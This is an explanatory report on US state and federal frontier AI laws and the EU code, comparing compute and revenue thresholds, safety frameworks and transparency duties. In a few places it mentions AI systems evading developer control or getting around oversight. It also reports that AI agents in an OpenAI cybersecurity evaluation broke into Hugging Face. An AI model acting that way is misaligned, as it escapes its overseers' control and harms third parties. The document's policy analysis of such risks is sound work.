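# Frontier AI Oversight: Proposals That Pair Disclosure Duties with Safety Duties

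## What these proposals ask for and how they came about

Frontier AI oversight consists of laws, bills and codes of practice for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators in several US states, Congress and the European Union have been writing them since 2023. Most demand that developers both disclose how they build and test their models and keep the risk of a disaster low, if necessary by holding a model back. By early December 2026, three US states had enacted such laws, the EU had a code of practice in operation, and Congress had several bills pending but had passed none.

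### The basic terms

In the US texts, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer a chemistry question and draft a contract. The texts use computing power as a proxy for capability, mainly because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested what the model can do. A developer that also passes a financial threshold is a "large developer" and has heavier duties.

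Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in these laws than in ordinary speech. New York and Illinois share a definition almost word for word, as a comparison of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of these ways:

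- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A biased hiring tool, or a chatbot that gives one person terrible advice, also falls well outside it. European rules cover more risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI texts, lists large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks in the EU code.

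A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, and in this field it usually tests for dangerous abilities. Evaluators pick an ability that worries them, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They build tasks that require it, run the model on those tasks with the tools a real attacker would have, and compare the results with a threshold set beforehand. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the evaluators may not have found the right way to draw it out.

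The New York and Illinois statutes both define a safety framework, which US bills call a frontier AI framework, as a developer's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. In practice, the developer promises to have specified safeguards in place before release if evaluations show that a model crosses a given threshold. Illinois also requires the framework to cover the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters, adjusted in training, that make up the model) and the risks of using models inside the company.

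### What developers know and outsiders do not

A developer has the model's weights, training records and all test results, including unfavorable ones. It can study a version of the model with the refusals removed and observe how millions of people use the finished product. An outside researcher typically has access only to the finished product, through an interface, after release.

The gap is even wider before release. The New York and Illinois statutes both require a public report when a company deploys a new model, and both define "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally without publishing this report. Serious incidents can happen during that period. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kelley (2026) reported the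 following month, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that the incident led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to seek new statutory language on containing models.

New York's legislators gave the information gap as a reason for their law. They acknowledged that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all developers provide consistent or sufficient information, and concluded that disclosure has to be mandatory and standardised. Ziosi (2026) starts from the same gap in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, noting that the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. That expertise is a reason to make companies disclose what they know, but it is also a reason to let them design their own safeguards, since officials might design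 worse ones. Much of the disagreement over these laws comes from people weighing these two reasons differently.

### A duty to disclose and a duty to be safe

The two demands are different, though easily confused. A safety duty is a legal duty to reduce risk, not just report on it. If a developer tests a model, finds that it gives real help with a biological weapon, publishes that finding accurately and releases the model anyway, it has met a pure disclosure duty but broken a safety duty. A company that has a safety duty but is not required to publish anything may be behaving well, but nobody outside can tell.

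Campaigners for stricter rules rely on this distinction. In a letter to Senate leaders of 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others argued that company openness will not be enough without "binding federal standards", which they wanted government rather than the companies to set. The letter mainly lists demands rather than presenting evidence, but it states the case for pairing the duties about as plainly as anyone has.

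Two versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act illustrate the difference. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the bill passed in June 2025, describes disclosure requirements and a ban on large developers releasing any frontier model that would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text has no such ban, but it requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and the state can seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework. The duty to comply is a safety duty of a sort, though the developer chooses most of what the framework contains.

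"Safety-first" is a political description of such proposals and has no settled legal meaning. Neither the New York nor the Illinois statute defines it, and a court would have little guidance in applying it, because the phrase doesn't specify how much priority safety should get or over what. The enforceable language consists of terms such as "unreasonable risk", "materially false or misleading" and "comply with".

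### From voluntary pledges to state law

The first rules were voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release and report publicly on the models' capabilities and limits. According to CSIS, OpenAI also openly advocated licensing for powerful models at that point. President Biden's executive order that autumn set the computing threshold that most state bills still use. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, leading developers (20 by CSIS's count) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each agreeing to publish a safety framework.

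Nobody could enforce these pledges, and companies kept them unevenly. CSIS cites one outside scorecard on the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Such grades depend heavily on what the scorecard's makers choose to grade, but these are consistent with what New York's legislators later found.

California tried to go straight from promises to a strong law. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have placed duties on auditors and the operators of computing clusters. Industry fought the bill hard. According to the think tank CSIS, European negotiators had never considered measures like the shutdown requirement or the duties on computing providers. Experts told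 CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. Later state bills dropped the shutdown power and the duties on computing providers, both of which industry had opposed, but kept the focus on the largest models. California's next law narrowed that focus further by adding a revenue test. Going by the texts alone, industry's objections did more to shape these later bills than Newsom's stated objection did.

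With the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert study, which appeared in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Its central idea goes by the name "trust but verify". Ziosi sets out the reasoning. Policymakers face an evidence dilemma: if they act early they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait they may leave the public exposed to serious harm. So the law should first of all produce evidence. It trusts companies to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. (The Carnegie report is a sympathetic account. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the California study.)

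Wiener's second attempt, SB 53 or the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed that design, though it kept more of the "trust" part than the "verify" part. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to CSIS, the bill gained a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire an outside evaluator, but the final text only requires them to disclose whether they used one.

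The EU arrived at similar requirements through a different process. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes four broadly worded duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. CSIS doubts that Europe exported its rules to the American states. It attributes the similarity to the same companies, academics and campaigners taking part in all these processes at once. For instance, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the California Report and was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU code's transparency chapter.

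New York took longer, and its bill changed more along the way. Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. It was then revised through a New York procedure called the chapter amendment. As MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, a governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor, sign the bill as passed, and have the legislature enact the changes afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she criticized the original bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Berman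 and Oberfield think the amendments considerably reduced the bill's reach.

The bill of January 2026 is called an amendment, but it repealed the original article of the General Business Law and replaced it with one much closer to SB 53. Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The official online code lists the whole article as effective on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

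According to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, Illinois legislators based SB 315 on the California and New York laws, and it passed both chambers almost unanimously in May 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law restores part of what California had dropped by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. Under the official text, now Public Act 104-0538, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from that date, but the safety framework and the audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028.

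### The federal bills

CSIS, whose analysis runs to June 2026, concluded that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. In the second half of the year, Congress tested whether that pattern still held.

In September, Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were under consideration. The most important series of proposals for frontier models began in early June with the draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) opened with the draft's preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law for three years, and reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did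 too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then turned part of this package into a stand-alone bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced that bill, the July version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan.

According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version would have set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules and required independent audits. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in force. It keeps outside checks on developers through independent verification organizations, private bodies licensed by the government to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Obernolte has not joined it, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

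Congress made little progress in between. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A week earlier, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators of both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. But none of the three serious frontier proposals that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted on 4 December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, is a bipartisan Senate bill.

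The three proposals are the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. It is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, as Maloy is a Republican. The sponsors' statements in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) divide along the two duties. Maloy wants companies to be able to show that they have done their homework before wide use, while Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself". The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

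Two years after the SB 1047 veto, the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals revive the idea of a safety duty that does not depend on the developer's own promises. The revised FRONTIER Act does not go that far, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues, who favour strong rules, call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

The White House has meanwhile acted without Congress. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release, and by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors would then have to start again in a Congress under Democratic control.

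### Legal status in December 2026

California's is the only one of the three state laws already in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect within weeks.

| Text | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Company pledge | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| SB 1047 | California bill | Dead; Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under the binding EU AI Act | In operation; the duties it details have applied since August 2025 |
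| SB 53 | California statute | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York statute (General Business Law, article 44-B) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois statute (Public Act 104-0538) | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | House draft, June 2026 | Not law; the July FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
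| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | House bill, Obernolte | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | House proposal, Trahan | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft, Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, Schiff | Not law |

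## Which developers and models are covered

The US laws apply a computing test first and a revenue test second. Regardless of revenue, they cover only those who train a model above the computing threshold. All of these "frontier developers" have some basic duties.

### The computing test

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A weather model would therefore fall outside the law no matter how much computing power was used to train it.

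The total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. This matters because developers now do a lot of their training after the original run. The law also covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

The compute threshold applies to each model separately. A company that trained fifty models with 5 × 10^25 operations each wouldn't be a frontier developer, even though its total would be 25 times the threshold.

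New York and Illinois use the same figure and the same counting rule. According to the New York State Senate text, the final RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research.

A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

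A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, which adds four more. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

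That is a bit over a third of the US threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only the active ones. Outsiders often can't apply the formula because many leading developers publish neither the size of their models nor the number of training tokens.

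The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so Llama 3.1 is well above it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, and its provider then has the heavier duties regardless of revenue. The provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

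### The money tests

California defines a large developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies and subsidiaries, so a small frontier developer counts as large if its parent company's revenue exceeds that threshold.

The revenue threshold seems to have resulted from bargaining. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes amendments that added a $100 million revenue test to spare smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

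New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced the definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois adopted the same test.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers above the basic one:

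- a large developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending;
- a very large developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

A developer enters the tier only if it meets both thresholds. Both figures include affiliates, cover the preceding 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company's accountants classify it. Only very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization.

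The June draft that preceded the bill had a larger gap in coverage. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of that draft with the state laws by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, even a basic frontier developer needed more than $50 million in revenue to be covered. A lab with no product could therefore have trained frontier models without having any duties under the draft. The July bill removed the revenue minimum from the basic tier. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision keeps the July thresholds, so everything below about FRONTIER refers to the July text.

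### Three invented developers

Suppose that on 1 January someone applies SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act to three companies that have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The first is a research lab that sells almost nothing and is funded by investors. The second is a challenger with a growing product, and the third is a giant that is one of the industry's leaders.

| | Research lab | Challenger | Giant |
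|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, last calendar year | $4 million | $320 million | $20 billion |
| Revenue, last 36 months | $6 million | $700 million | $35 billion |
| AI spending, last 36 months | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $40 billion |
| Status under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large developer |
| Status under July FRONTIER | Frontier developer | Large developer | Very large developer |

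Surprisingly, the research lab stays in the basic tier under both texts because its revenue is too low. It has spent three times what the July FRONTIER Act requires of a large developer, and the spending test looks designed for this kind of company. If the bill required revenue *or* spending, the lab would count as large. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is a real example of such a company. It had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without a product to sell. The gap is fairly narrow, since one $50 million licensing deal would lift the lab over the revenue threshold. But it benefits the labs that outsiders know least about, because a basic-tier lab doesn't have to publish anything if it releases no models.

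The two texts treat the challenger differently because it is far above FRONTIER's $50 million threshold but below California's $500 million. FRONTIER's figure covers three years, so it averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the California figure.

SB 53 has no higher category for the largest developers, so they have the same duties as a company with $600 million in revenue.

A developer can also be large under California's SB 53 but only basic under the July federal bill. One example would be a retailer with $50 billion in revenue that spent $400 million on AI and trained one frontier model. The two measures also update at different times. A company whose sales surge in February doesn't become large under SB 53 until the following January, but under the federal bill it would become large within a month of crossing the threshold.

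All three companies would have the EU's heavier duties if they offered their models there, because only the computing counts.

### Where computing power misleads

When different companies build models in similar ways at around the same time, the models trained with more computing power are usually more capable. Several common practices weaken this relationship.

The US computing threshold can miss models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the threshold, and it can acquire a good share of the teacher's ability. The US definitions have no clause that adds the teacher's computing to the student's total. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the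 distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, but the final version has no such clause. The teacher's developer will presumably have assessed the more capable model already, which offers some reassurance when one company makes both, but much less when a competitor has built the student from the teacher's public answers and added none of the teacher's safeguards.

Another problem is that the 10^26 threshold excludes computation at the time of use. A developer can get results that would otherwise require a bigger model by letting a finished model reason for longer, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. The laws capture part of this effect, because the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length does count. But a model that finishes training below the threshold stays below it, however much computation goes into running it later.

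A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations can also become too strict and too lax at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford that many operations, including companies well behind the leaders that the threshold was never meant to cover. Meanwhile, better training methods reduce the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given ability. If that number halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, far below the threshold.

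Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so it can be unclear who counts as its developer. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of computing. A company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing almost certainly doesn't qualify, even though the altered model may still count as a frontier model. The Illinois and July FRONTIER definitions lack that wording, so whether such a company qualifies is more debatable under them.

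Under California's vetoed bill, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's duties extended to derivatives, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make the modifier responsible once the change uses more than about a third of the original model's computing. Both rules depend on how much computing the change took, but removing a model's refusals, which may be the most dangerous change, takes a tiny fraction of either amount.

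Foreign developers are mostly covered on paper. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer is not limited to American companies, and its revenue test is not limited to American sales. The RAISE Act covers a foreign model that someone deploys or operates in New York, and the July FRONTIER Act covers entities in "interstate or foreign commerce". Enforcement is difficult when a foreign company posts its weights online, because it may have no customers or revenue in the United States to lose, unlike a company that sells access to Americans. Penalising the company also won't bring back weights that are already public.

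There is a case for the computing test even if it doesn't measure danger precisely. A developer can count operations in advance, so it knows its duties in time to act on them. A test of dangerous abilities would be easier to dispute, because legislators would have to decide which abilities count, how hard evaluators must try to draw them out and who settles disagreements. And if dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, watching those models gives officials some warning before models trained with less computing have them too. That last argument is good only if someone can change the rules in response.

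### Who can move the thresholds

In California, only the legislature can change the definition of covered developers. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General do so by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* say it must consider whether developers can tell early that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer, as well as thresholds in federal law and international standards. These criteria favour computing and revenue over any direct measure of danger, although outsiders can check a listed company's revenue far more easily than any developer's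 training compute.

The July FRONTIER Act lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that this is intentional. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether an increase is warranted.

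This fits badly with the bill's own criteria. They direct the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude those who don't, taking account of advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the Under Secretary couldn't lower it. A reasonable argument for the restriction is that it stops an unelected official from extending regulation to companies that Congress chose to leave out. But Congress would then have to pass a new law each time models below the threshold gained dangerous abilities. The EU, by contrast, let the Commission adjust its computing threshold in either direction.

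### Burdened entrants or missed dangers

Critics of thresholds make two competing complaints: that the rules burden companies trying to challenge the leaders, and that they miss small companies that may be just as dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

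The complaint about entrants is the weaker of the two, at least for now. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips lower the cost, but anyone who trains a frontier model from scratch still needs a great deal of money, and developers with little revenue have only the basic duties. The complaint is stronger against the July FRONTIER Act's large tier, where a heavily funded challenger would need a published safety framework and yearly audits while its sales were still modest, though it would already have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

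The danger from small companies is harder to address. A company with a distilled or cheaply modified model can fall outside these laws, without even a duty to report an accident. Lowering the computing threshold would cover some of these companies, along with many harmless ones, but would do little about someone who alters a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. A rule for distilled models like New York's original one would be more targeted, though regulators would have to find out where a distilled model's training data came from.

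## What must be published

The rules for frontier developers deal with three kinds of public information. A safety framework describes how a company manages risk across all its frontier models. A transparency report describes one model and what the company found when it assessed that model's risks. Training disclosure describes the data, computing power and methods the company used to build the model. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act require frameworks and transparency reports but ask for almost nothing about training, which separate laws and bills cover.

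The duty to publish frameworks is the least disputed of these. CSIS sees signs of an emerging consensus around it, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. At the federal level, it is unclear whether the July duties set out below survive in Trahan's November revision, because Hashim and colleagues' summary of the revision doesn't cover publication duties.

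### The safety framework

Only large developers have to write a framework. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists ten topics that the framework must cover. Section 4 of the July FRONTIER text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists nine, mostly in similar words.

| Topic | SB 53 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | How the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices | Same |
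| Capability thresholds | How it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and assesses models against them | Same, as two items |
| Mitigations | How it applies safeguards in response to those assessments | No separate item |
| Decision to go ahead | How it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company | Similar, but for any internal use |
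| Outside assessors | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Same |
| Updates | When it revises the framework, and when a changed model needs a new report | Same |
| Security | How it protects unreleased model weights from tampering and theft | Same |
| Incidents | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Same |
| Governance | How it makes sure that staff carry out the framework | Same |
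| Internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of models, including a model that gets around oversight | No separate item |

The missing item on mitigations is probably a drafting slip. The July text requires developers to review "such mitigation" before release, although no earlier item covers how they respond to the dangers they find. Its definition of a framework also includes mitigation. The gap on internal use matters more. Under the July text, a company would have to publish how it decides whether to use a model internally, but not how it manages the risk once staff are using it. It would, however, have to send the government confidential summaries of those risks.

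Both lists name topics and leave the answers to the developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they handle catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it doesn't use any. The July FRONTIER Act would go further by giving the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements for frameworks.

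SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) therefore advises companies to treat the framework as a living document. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the first framework would be due one year after enactment or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The bill would also require a yearly review and give developers 30 days to justify a change.

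The 30 days run from the date of the change, so a developer can explain a change after making it. It could loosen a threshold on 1 June, release a model under the looser rule on 2 June and explain the change at the end of the month. An attentive reader might spot the change sooner in the model's transparency report, but neither text requires the report to mention it.

### The transparency report

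The transparency report is due before or at the same time as the release of a new frontier model, or of a substantially modified version of an old one. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must give:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

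A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model under its framework;
- the results;
- how far outside evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

The basic list of required disclosures is short. The hypothetical research lab from the coverage comparison, with $3 billion in spending and almost no sales, could release a frontier model in California without publishing anything about whether the model helps with biological weapons.

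The July FRONTIER Act has a single list of what all frontier developers must publish. It drops the website address, adds a description of any substantial modification and includes the risk assessments and their results. This may not close California's gap, because the assessments are those a developer conducts under its framework. Only large developers need a framework, so a smaller one may have no assessments to report.

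The July text also leaves unclear whether summaries are enough. It calls for information about "each assessment" but later refers to "the summaries". Whatever the developer supplies must be machine-readable, which would let researchers compare many reports automatically. A developer that releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, for instance to a defence agency, could postpone publication until the first ordinary release, provided the Under Secretary gets the report on time.

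Companies already publish similar documents, called "system cards" or "model cards", and SB 53 accepts these if they contain the required information. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill, which the California Assembly analysis reproduces, that the requirements would formalise what it and many competitors already did, and that without them competition could push developers to disclose less.

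The committee worried that model cards vary so much in detail that readers may wrongly conclude that one company's models are safer than another's. SB 53 only partly fixes this, since it standardises the headings but not the tests reported under them. Two large developers can both report that their models stayed below their biology thresholds, even if the thresholds differ and one developer's tests were much harder than the other's.

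The case for publishing results rests partly on the history of tobacco. The California Report pointed out that cigarette companies concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and it recommended making AI developers' own risk findings accessible to policymakers and outside experts. The comparison supports requiring companies to publish what they find. That requirement does little about a company that avoids looking for risks, because the report SB 53 requires covers only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for.

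### What the two documents omit about training

Neither list requires a developer to disclose what data it trained on, how many operations it used, how large the model is or which training methods it applied. A reader can infer that training took more than 10^26 operations, since otherwise no report would be due, but not how many more.

Some information about training data bears directly on safety. Suppose two models both fail to help with a virology task. One developer removed the relevant papers from the training data, while the other left them in and trained the model to refuse. The test results look the same, but someone who obtains the second model's weights can probably restore the ability much more easily. A model whose training data included the test questions may also score well without having the general ability the test is supposed to measure. A developer may list data filtering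 among the mitigations in its framework, but neither text requires it to.

### Disclosing how a model was built

AB 2013, a separate California statute passed in 2024, requires developers who make a generative AI system available to Californians to post documentation about its training data on their websites. The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022. The digest of SB 53 on CalMatters' site describes AB 2013 as existing law. The statute has no computing or revenue test, so it covers a small company's image generator as well as a frontier model.

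The documentation is a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including their sources or owners, how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data (data that another model or program generated). The developer must also state whether it bought or licensed the data and whether it cleaned them. This information is more useful to copyright holders and people worried about privacy than to anyone assessing catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't require developers to disclose computing power, and they can give the number of data points as a general range.

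The developer xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* cites Trahan's office as saying that the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the law for three years.

A federal bill would ask for more. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) one year to write disclosure rules. Its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Mike Lawler. They argue, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), that the public generally cannot find out what data companies use or how they train and test their models.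 The rules would have to cover:

- the sources of training data, how the company collects them and whether it keeps data from people's use of the model;
- the size and composition of the data, in broad terms, and how the company governs them;
- the model's intended purposes, known limitations, past edits and the date at which its training data end;
- the computing power used to train and run it;
- its performance on standard tests, including its precautions in twelve sensitive areas, from medical questions and weapons to elections and hiring;
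- the languages it supports, and how the company aligns it with federal risk standards or with a published specification of how models should behave.

The bill covers more than frontier models. It applies to a company if its model passes 10^26 operations, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, health, consumers or civil rights. The bill exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the term. If it means models whose developers publish the training data along with the weights, the public would lose little information through the exemption. If publishing the weights is enough, the exemption would excuse many developers who have never described their data.

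The FTC would decide which information goes on the company's website, which goes on a central government site and which stays with the agency. The bill lets the agency withhold some information from public display, such as sensitive or personal data and anything that would compromise a model's cybersecurity.

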